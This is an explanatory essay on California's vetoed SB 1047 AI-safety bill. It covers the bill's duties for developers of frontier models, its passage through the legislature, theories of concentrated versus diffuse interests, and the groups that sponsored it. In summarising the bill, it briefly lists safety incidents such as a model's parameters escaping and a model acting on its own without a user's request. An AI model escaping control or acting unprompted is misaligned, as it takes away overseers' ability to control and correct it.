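# California's SB 1047 fight as a contest of concentrated and diffuse interests

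## What SB 1047 would have required and how it moved through Sacramento

Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies training the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

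The bill drew far more attention than state legislation usually does because several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California and Congress had passed no comparable law. Its duties would have fallen on a concentrated interest, a small number of companies that each had enough at risk to pay for influencing the outcome. It would have protected everyone whom an AI-enabled disaster might hurt, but that interest was so diffuse that hardly anyone stood to gain enough to act alone.

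### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Training a covered model had to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The company that trained the model made its own reasonable estimate of the cost. When the bill appeared, no existing model was publicly known to meet both tests. The bill covered companies that did business in California, wherever they were based.

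The two tests cover the same models when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper, a model just over the 10^26 line would cost less than $100 million to train, and the law would no longer cover it. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million floor was set in the statute and could change only with inflation. A start-up spending $20 million to train a model from scratch would therefore have stayed outside the law whatever the agency did.

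Companies often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Below that line, responsibility was meant to stay with the original developer, whose duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Oddly, the list of derivatives, taken literally, omits copies that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although the original developer still had to test for the risk that others would modify its model.

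The harms in question, "critical harms", were of four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
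- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definitions put no number on "mass casualties", but their exclusions narrowed the bill considerably. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the model was one component of a larger piece of software and had not materially added to that software's ability to do damage. The bill was not meant to address job losses, biased decisions, deepfakes or most of the other things people complained about in AI in 2024.

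### What a developer had to do

The bill required the developer to write and adopt its own safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing critical harm, before training began. The plan had to describe the company's protections, its testing procedure, the conditions under which it would shut the model down and how it might later change the plan, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The tests had to cover both the model itself and what other people might do by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or removing its safeguards. The company had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the plan every year. It also had to publish a copy, blacking out only trade secrets, legally confidential material and details that could endanger the public. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

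No official had to approve either the plan or the model before release. Instead, the developer had a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, and means roughly what a sensible person would have done in the same position. California already had a general rule of this sort. In the staff analysis for its April 2024 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited the section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. The bill added specific steps to this general duty and required developers to take them in advance.

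A court deciding whether a developer had met the standard would have considered four things, none of them conclusive: how good the protocol was, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks. The comparison with other companies meant that industry practice would partly determine the standard. A company could not easily have defended a weak protocol if its rivals had written better ones, but the comparison would have mattered little if all their protocols were weak.

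Before training began, the bill would also have required the developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded and sophisticated attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. It therefore did not apply to copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and modify it.

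Before using or releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

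From January 1, 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days of a model's first release or use. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model's parameters, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

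The bill would also have barred developers from preventing employees from‌ taking evidence of a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. Unlike the rest of the bill, this protection extended to dangers from models that were not covered, even if the employer had broken no law. It also applied to contractors and unpaid advisers on these risks. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates.

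The bill would have placed separate duties on operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines.

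### Who would have enforced it

The Attorney General would have been the main enforcer of these duties and could sue a developer for damages, civil penalties or a court order. The penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, theft or harm to property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A court order was available for any violation, so the state had some power to act before harm occurred. Employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation. The bill gave other members of the public no new right to sue, so the people at risk would have depended on an elected official to act for them.

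A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" usually means the most capable and expensive models of their time) would have approved the agency's rules on thresholds and audits. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. One seat was for a member of the AI industry and another for a member of the open-source community, but no board member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

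The bill also called for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would support research and give more people access to machines that only large companies could afford. The bill itself would have created only a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster and report by January 2026, if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

### From SB 294 to the veto

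Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and steered it through the legislature. He had tried out the idea in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do without yet imposing any rules. Wiener said that SB 1047 drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that he was acting because Congress had not. Three outside organisations, the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode, sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they proposed it and worked with him to pass it.

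A bill must pass both chambers, the 40-seat Senate and the 80-seat Assembly. In each, it goes first to policy committees, which judge its substance, and then, if it would cost the state money, to an appropriations committee. That committee can hold expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide later, in one batch, which of them go forward and in what form. Many bills die there without a public debate. Those that get through go to a vote of the whole chamber. Open States, a site that copies the legislature's official records, gives SB 1047's history up to July 2024, and LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) adds the vote that put the bill on the suspense file. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists one of the later steps, the Assembly committee report of August 15.

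| Date | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener introduces SB 294 | |
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file | 7–0 |
| May 16 | The same committee releases it with amendments | 5–0 |
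| May 21 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee releases it | |
| August 28 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |
| November 30 | Deadline for overriding the veto | |

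Sources differ slightly on the last two counts. Some give the Assembly vote as 49–15, and an early status line in LegiScan's *Comments* (2024) gives the Senate vote as 29–9.

The no votes understate legislators' reluctance to support the bill. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all the seats, 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, so a member who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists both Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee as not voting on May 16, and Open States lists three more Republicans as not voting in the Assembly privacy committee on June 18. Seven senators also did not vote on the bill on the floor in May.

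The June hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lasted 55 minutes, the longest of those timed on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) page. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing took 42 minutes. The full chambers debated the bill more briefly: 4 minutes in the Senate in May, 15 in the Assembly in August, and 2 when the bill returned to the Senate. Very little of any bargaining over the bill can have happened in those floor debates.

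The bill returned to the Senate because the Assembly had amended it. When the second chamber amends a bill, the first must vote again on the new version, a step called concurrence. Among other changes, the August amendments removed a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division. Even so, the Senate approved the amended bill by 30 to 9, a narrower margin than the 32 to 1 vote in May. Because the ayes fell by only two, on balance most of the new opposition came from senators who had not voted the first time.

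The bill then went to Newsom, who had until September 30 to act, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In California, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, objecting chiefly that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which takes 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate's 30 ayes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. Wiener would have needed votes from Assembly members who had opposed the bill or not voted on it, and they would have had to defy a governor of the majority party. The deadline passed without an override, and the last official entry for SB 1047 is still "Consideration of Governor's veto pending."

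## Why a few large interests are expected to beat many small ones

Economists and political scientists have reasons to expect that a few parties with a lot at stake will beat millions with a little at stake, though they have argued since the 1960s about when that expectation fails. The expectation concerns political influence rather than votes. If everyone affected by SB 1047 had voted on it out of self-interest, a handful of developers would have lost to 39 million Californians.

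### Olson's condition

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many scholars had assumed that they would.

The difficulty arises because such groups usually want a collective good, which benefits everyone in the group once anyone obtains it, including those who contributed nothing. Examples are protection from a disaster, for the people who live nearby, and the defeat of a costly law, for the companies that would have had to obey it.

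Suppose that the good is worth V to the whole group and costs C to obtain, and that one member receives a fraction F of the benefit. That member gains from paying the entire cost alone only if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C/V.

If a good costs a tenth of what it is worth to a group, a member gains by buying it alone only if that member receives more than a tenth of the benefit. If no member does, they have to share the cost. Each then has a reason to hold back, because a member who gives nothing still gets the good if the others pay, and one small contribution won't buy it if they don't. This free riding can leave a group without something worth many times its price.

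In what Olson calls a "privileged" group, at least one member would gain enough to bear the full cost alone, so somebody will probably act. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but it is small enough for people to notice who isn't contributing, and it may or may not cooperate. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. Larger groups are also less likely to have a few members who together have enough at stake to cover the cost, and they spend more on finding everyone, bargaining over shares and running an organisation.

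Olson argues that a latent group can organise through selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether an individual contributes. A union can make membership compulsory, for example. In Olson's view, most large lobbies sustain themselves through such incentives and lobby as a by-product. A group already organised for another purpose, such as a trade association, also has an advantage when a new bill appears because it doesn't have to organise from scratch. The people an AI disaster might hurt do not already belong to a comparable body.

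Small groups have free riders too. A company that gets a fifth of the benefit will spend another dollar on the common cause only if that dollar brings the group more than five, even though the group would gain from any dollar that brought in more than one. The member with the most at stake therefore tends to pay more than its share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Companies that want fewer rivals in the market can still be political allies, because a campaign for lower taxes or against a regulation benefits from every firm that joins it.

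### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented so that the bill's benefits exactly equal its costs. A bill reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. On average it prevents $10 million of damage a year, or about 26 cents for each of 39 million Californians. It costs each of five developers $2 million a year, or $10 million in total. Someone who only added up the gains and losses would be indifferent to the bill.

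Now suppose that a campaign able to decide the bill's fate costs $500,000.

| | One of 39 million residents | One of five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Group's total stake (V) | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Member's fraction (F) | 1/39,000,000 | 1/5 |
| Member's own stake (F × V) | 26 cents | $2 million |
| Result of paying $500,000 alone, first year | a loss of nearly $500,000 | a gain of $1.5 million |

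Any one of the developers would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign alone, so they are a privileged group. No resident has a financial reason to make a ten-minute phone call, because ten minutes of almost anyone's time is worth more than 26 cents.

Nobody can buy a political result with certainty, so the value of spending is the stake multiplied by how much the spending changes the odds. If $500,000 raises the chance of defeating the bill by 30 percentage points, the spending is worth $600,000 to one developer in the first year alone, which is still more than it costs. A single phone call from a resident hardly changes the odds.

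If the benefit is ten times larger, the bill prevents $100 million of damage a year and costs the developers $10 million. The bill is clearly worth having, but each resident's share of the benefit is still only $2.56 a year. The total benefit would have to exceed $19.5 trillion a year, more than four times California's yearly economic output, for a single resident to gain by paying for the whole campaign. Olson allowed that if the benefit were a thousand or a million times the cost, someone in a large group might provide a very small amount of the good, but he thought this hardly ever happened in practice.

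The same imbalance would exist even if the benefit were ten times smaller and the bill were a waste of money. So the failure of such a bill is no evidence about whether it deserved to pass.

The example assumes that residents have equal shares, which they don't in reality. An insurer that would bear 1 percent of the loss has $100,000 a year at stake in the original version and $1 million in the larger one, enough to pay for the campaign by itself. Olson expected unequal groups to do better for this reason. If he is right, self-interested support for a bill like SB 1047 should be more likely to come from insurers, utilities or hospitals than from households.

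People with small stakes can be on the developers' side too. If developers pass their costs on, millions of customers pay slightly more for AI or wait longer for it. These customers have no more reason to lobby than the people at risk, but the developers are already lobbying for the result the customers would prefer.

Some of the people who stand to gain cannot vote in California. If half of the damage in the example fell outside the state, the benefit to Californians would drop to $5 million a year, or 13 cents each, while the developers' costs stayed at $10 million. A legislator who considered only her constituents would conclude that the costs outweighed the benefits, although the total benefit had not changed. People who are not yet born have even less influence, because they can't vote, donate or complain, and nobody can offer them a selective incentive. They depend entirely on living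 people who care about them. Both sides can claim to speak for them, since future people would gain from avoiding a catastrophe and from any medical or scientific advances that AI brings sooner.

If Olson is right, we would expect the developers to have paid for their own lobbying on SB 1047 and the people at risk to have hardly organised. This predicts which side will make an effort, but predicting which side will win also requires assuming that officials respond to that effort.

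### When an industry wants to be regulated

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler adopted Olson's conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than consumers, and he expected politicians to side with the producers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, rather than trying to escape it, because the state can do things for it that no company can do for itself.

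The state can pay subsidies, hold back substitutes for the industry's product, fix prices and, perhaps most usefully, keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also cited an estimate that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. People now call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

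A rule sincerely meant to improve safety can have the same effect. In a later restatement, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observed that large drug companies cope with the cost of proving a new drug safe far better than small innovators do. The American banking reforms of 2010 likewise drove many smaller banks out of business. In AI, if a safety plan and an audit cost $2 million (another invented figure) regardless of the model's size, they add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model.

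On this account, at least some of the largest developers should have supported SB 1047, while smaller competitors fought it. The $100 million threshold complicates this prediction, because a start-up below it would have had no obligations. The relative burden would have been heaviest for a company that had just crossed it. Stigler explained such exemptions by arguing that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent. He also accepted that some regulation hurts the industry, and said that the same theory explained those exceptions. A theory this flexible is hard to refute, so it's worth testing its more specific prediction about large developers.

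An industry can also use regulation against a different industry. Stigler's main test looked at American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucking. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less of a threat from trucking, and where the roads were good. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel ones.

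Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, feared something similar for AI. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the income of politically influential groups such as teachers, doctors and lawyers. It also assumes that regulators respond to pressure from such groups, or from politicians those groups have pressured.

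Ball then imagined working at the proposed Frontier Model Division. The FBI would take over if terrorists used AI to attack a water plant, and without such attacks the staff would have little to do except file paperwork and would want to prove their worth. In his example, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and the teachers' unions object. The Division would have no authority over schooling, but it would hold the safety certificates of the models the parents were using. It could decide that a developer's assurances fell short, demand records or encourage a lawsuit, and grateful legislators could reward it with staff and new powers. In the version of the bill that Ball discussed, the Division could also lower the computing threshold for fine-tuned models without limit, and no minimum cost protected small projects.

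Ball was describing a kind of capture, though he did not use the word, in which groups outside the regulated industry sway the regulator. The final text met part of his objection by dropping the Division and setting a minimum cost for fine-tuning. The new board's ban on financial interests in regulated companies would have done less to reassure him, because it guarded against influence from developers, and he was worried about influence from outside the industry.

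His argument is weaker on why the unions would need a safety regulator. If they are as powerful as he assumes, they can ask the legislature directly for a law on AI in schools. One reader also replied that without a modest law, politicians would pass a broader and worse one after the first scandal. No agency ever opened, so the SB 1047 case can't settle the question.

### Power without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that companies could often get their way without lobbying. In 1977 he wrote of the "privileged position of business" (Blokland, *Politics is no Match for Business*). Farrelly (2007) summarises the mechanism from Lindblom's 1982 article in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. Many market reforms lead to unemployment or a sluggish economy because each company invests less when investment looks less profitable, without any company having to make a threat.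 Officials know this and avoid such reforms, which limits change but doesn't stop it completely.

If this is how it works, officials should have weakened or rejected SB 1047 for fear of losing jobs and investment, whether or not developers lobbied them. The fear should have been strongest in whoever is responsible for the whole state's economy. This prediction is hard to test because an official who worries about investment may give the same speech as one who has heard from a lobbyist.

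The bill's reach beyond California's borders made threatening to leave less useful. If a company had moved its headquarters to Texas, California would have lost offices and tax revenue, but the company would still have been subject to the law unless it gave up its Californian customers.

Later scholars narrowed Lindblom's idea. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), a commentary on recent studies of business power, describes states and companies as depending on each other. Ireland built its economy around American technology firms, which came to rely on Irish tax policy. Hungary's government courted German carmakers while it imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks. This kind of power therefore belongs to the particular firms that a government's growth plans rely on. In 2024, California's AI companies were probably more like the German carmakers than the foreign banks.

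### How the many can win

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper is best known for the claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", which he made in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the closing chapter of a book on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Salience means how much voters care about an issue compared with others. When few people are watching, officials defer to the industry's experts and settle the details with them in private. Politicians worry about the next election once many people are watching, but voters can follow only a few issues at a time, so most rules never get this kind of attention.

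A study by Mark Smith, described in American Affairs, supports this. It covered more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. However, public attention doesn't always work against business. Culpepper notes that united business groups lost a Swiss vote on executive pay but defeated a proposed inheritance tax after persuading the press and the public that it would kill small and medium-sized firms.

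By this reasoning, developers should have lost the fight over SB 1047 if ordinary voters cared a great deal about the bill, and won if they did not. Press coverage is a poor measure of how much voters cared, because a bill can be famous among engineers and investors while most voters have never heard of it. The details of such a bill are still left to specialists.

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, disputes the view of Olson's followers that scattered groups such as consumers are weak. He thinks scholars have overstated the difficulty of organising, and argues that convincing legislators that a demand is legitimate matters more. Activists do this by forming "legitimacy coalitions" with regulators and parts of industry around a story about the public good, such as protection from harm. His examples of weak interests that prevailed come from European farm policy and American drug policy.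 His argument implies that SB 1047 should have advanced as its supporters won over people in industry and government who could vouch for it.

Somebody still has to pay the staff who do the persuading. Jack Walker, a political scientist who studied American interest groups in the 1980s, stressed the role of patrons, the donors and foundations that help these groups start and survive. If patrons matter as much as he thought, we would expect them to have paid for the campaign for SB 1047, with little money coming from the people at risk.

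Patrons fit awkwardly into Olson's theory, which is about self-interest. Olson himself said it was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. In the worked example, a little altruism could be enough to fund the whole campaign. Someone who values a dollar for a stranger at slightly more than five cents for herself would value the $10 million benefit at more than $500,000, the full cost of the campaign. Most people with such feelings don't have $500,000 to spare, but the campaign needs only one who does among 39 million residents. The average resident's motives then matter much less than those of a few unusual and wealthy people.

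Advocacy groups that rely on this kind of support have to respond to what their patrons want, even when the groups want something else, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* observes. Opponents can then say that a group speaks for its donors and not for the public. On Trumbull's view, that charge could do real damage, because legitimacy is what the group most needs.

### What money buys

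All of these accounts need checking against a wide range of cases, since people tend to remember the lobbying campaigns that ended in a scandal or a surprise. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), is the largest attempt to do this. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each about the last issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, many of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 people, identified 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, and followed each issue for about four years. Around 40 percent of the advocates were government officials, who often pushed for a result themselves.

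According to the book's summary on Chicago Reference, 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending the policy already in place.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, suggests why money made so little difference. It found that business groups were much richer than citizen groups, but the two often worked on the same side, so the opposing sides of an issue usually had fairly similar resources. Rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side.

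The paper also describes a campaign to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported repeal, nobody organised against it, and only two members of the House voted no. But the Senate delayed the bill until time ran out, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made repeal affordable was gone. Easy early votes evidently don't guarantee a law, and a defeat isn't always final. Six years later, after a series of court rulings, the government stopped collecting the tax on long-distance calls.

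Other writers have drawn narrower conclusions from this work. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the positions of a small top tier of groups still influence what passes, even though total spending on the two sides may cancel out. A Cato Institute review of the book stresses that money secures a group a part in the contest but doesn't guarantee victory, and that the problems of the poor were missing from the agenda.

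The sample is also a poor test of Olson's theory, which is mostly about groups that never organise. An issue could enter the sample only if at least one organisation was already lobbying on it, so the sample leaves those groups out. SB 1047 had three sponsoring organisations from the beginning, so the findings of Baumgartner and his co-authors may fit it better, although they studied lobbying in Washington, not Sacramento.

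If the pattern held in California, SB 1047 should have failed because it tried to change existing policy, and each side's spending should explain little of the outcome. The veto fits that prediction, but it also fits Lindblom's account and, if most voters weren't paying attention, Culpepper's. The evidence useful for distinguishing these accounts is therefore who took which side, who paid, and what moved the officials who decided.

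| Account | Prediction about SB 1047 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Developers pay for their own lobbying; the people at risk hardly organise | Large numbers of residents give time or money unprompted |
| Stigler | Some of the largest developers support the bill as a burden on smaller rivals | The largest developers all oppose it |
| Lindblom | Officials weaken or reject it for fear of losing investment, even without lobbying | Officials show no concern about jobs or investment |
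| Culpepper | Developers lose if voters care strongly about the bill, and win if they don't | Developers win although voters rank the issue highly, or lose although voters ignore it |
| Trumbull | The bill advances as supporters win over allies in industry and government | It stalls despite such allies, or advances without them |
| Walker | Donors and foundations pay for the campaign in favour | Small contributions from the people at risk pay for it |
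| Baumgartner and colleagues | Existing policy survives, and the balance of spending explains little | The bill becomes law, or the balance of spending clearly decides its fate |

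## Who organised support for the bill

Three non-profit organisations lobbied for SB 1047 from the start, although hardly anyone had a financial reason to do so. The senator who wrote the bill went to them for help, and donors who feared an AI catastrophe had already paid for much of the expertise he found. None of the three grew out of a movement of worried residents.

### A senator in search of allies

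Scott Wiener seems to have become interested in AI through people he met in San Francisco. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quotes a New York Times report that Wiener went to a series of "A.I. salons" in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The blogger also writes that someone asked his own former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car, and a few months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart. These conversations may have given Wiener the idea for the bill, but they didn't provide an organised group of voters to support it.

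After introducing SB 294, his statement of intent, Wiener needed help turning it into a full bill. In July 2024, Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of SB 1047, reported that he had contacted the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, that the Center had then set up a separate lobbying organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and that Wiener had then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor his bill. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast that the Center created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for advice.

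Political scientists call someone in Wiener's position a policy entrepreneur, a person who puts time and reputation into a cause before any organised group demands it. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that such people are fairly common in Washington.

Wiener explained his reasons to a Senate committee on April 23, 2024, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). He said Congress had failed for years to act on social media and data privacy despite bipartisan support, and he didn't want California to wait again until people were being harmed. He added that he had decided against requiring a government licence before a model's release, which some people had wanted.

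Dean Ball, the technology writer who feared that interest groups would capture the Frontier Model Division, described the same motive less kindly, arguing in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Wiener and his colleagues saw themselves as the only grown-ups in American technology policy. The two men largely agree about why Wiener acted but disagree about whether a state senator should make rules for the whole country.

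*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes someone working on the bill who said that Wiener had lost many relationships and political partners over it. Ball, who opposed the bill and so had less reason to exaggerate Wiener's courage, also thought that he had alienated what was arguably the most important interest group for a man who hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress. The bill's beneficiaries could offer him little in return, because people who escape a disaster rarely learn that they were in danger. He did gain national attention, which is useful to an ambitious politician.

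Other legislators were often persuadable because they knew little about the subject. Scott Wilk, the committee's vice chair, said at the April hearing that much of it was "over our heads", so he had abstained in the Judiciary Committee. He had since been reading about AI and would now vote yes, because the federal government wasn't acting and he preferred to err on the side of safety. His change of mind suggests that a few informed advocates on either side could have a lot of influence in Sacramento, at least early on.

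### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

Of the three sponsors, the Action Fund had the focus closest to the bill's list of critical harms. Dan Hendrycks founded its parent, the Center for AI Safety, after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* describes the center as a San Francisco non-profit with more than a dozen employees, which in May 2023 published a widely signed statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority.

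By Ball's account, the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jack Walker thought such groups depend on patrons of this kind. The Center was a charity that also did research, and American law limits how much a charity can lobby, so the $10 million doesn't measure what anyone spent on SB 1047. The limit on lobbying was part of the reason for creating the Action Fund.

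Neither Ball nor Pirate Wires gives a figure for the sponsors' lobbying in Sacramento. For comparison, LAist (2024) reported that Google spent $10.7 million on influencing California's government between July and September 2024, more than Open Philanthropy had given the Center in total. Google was then fighting a proposal to make it pay news outlets. It had averaged only about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, so a large company can evidently increase its spending sharply at short notice when its interests are threatened.

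The Action Fund supplied technical knowledge, a professional lobbyist and a website that urged visitors to contact their legislators. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified for it in the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) credits him with a big role in drafting the bill. Ball and Pirate Wires both say the Center or its Action Fund effectively wrote it. Calvin described the work as technical advice and said Wiener and his staff made the final decision on everything in the text.

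These accounts are compatible, since sponsors in California often supply a bill's first draft and the legislator decides what to keep. One of Ball's examples suggests that the Center did not get everything it wanted. He writes that, earlier in 2024, it had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, while the threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher.

### Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action

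Encode Justice, later renamed Encode, is an organisation of young people concerned about AI. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told the April hearing that it had 1,000 members across all inhabited continents and had advised the White House and the European Union. He warned of biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and argued that young people would live longest with the consequences of decisions made now. Besides catastrophic risks, the group campaigned on making AI "equitable".

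Gandhi closed by asking for a yes vote on behalf of "the millions of young people I represent". They had not chosen him, and most had presumably never heard of his organisation. Anyone who speaks for a diffuse interest has this problem, because people who had organised themselves would choose their own spokesmen. The organisation's thousand members are slight evidence against Olson's expectation that people with small stakes won't give their time. They were scattered around the world, though, so few can have been California voters.

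Economic Security California Action belongs to a different part of politics. Astral Codex Ten calls its parent organisation a "generic progressive nonprofit" that wanted people to share the benefits of AI more widely. The California group's director, Teri Olle, used her two minutes at the April hearing to talk about concentrated economic power. She said a handful of companies controlled the computing power that AI research needs, and so decided what researchers could build. Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's main AI laboratory had 68 of its own.

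Both organisations brought the bill support that the Action Fund could not easily provide. Encode Justice brought young campaigners and later helped to recruit actors. Economic Security California Action helped the bill gain initial support among Californian progressives who cared more about corporate power than about extinction. Ball and Pirate Wires traced the Center's money in some detail but did not say who funded the other two groups, so their evidence of effective altruist funding covers one of the three sponsors.

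### How CalCompute joined two agendas

Olle's remedy was CalCompute, the public computing cluster. It is not entirely clear how it ended up in the same bill as the safety rules. Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, says only that someone apparently made a deal to combine the two wish lists.

The spring and summer versions of the bill included parts of Olle's agenda besides the CalCompute cluster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in June that developers and the operators of large clusters would have to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers. Operators could still have offered universities free or discounted access. The consultants planning CalCompute would have had to give priority to the safe and secure deployment of large models, so the cluster was also part of the safety agenda.

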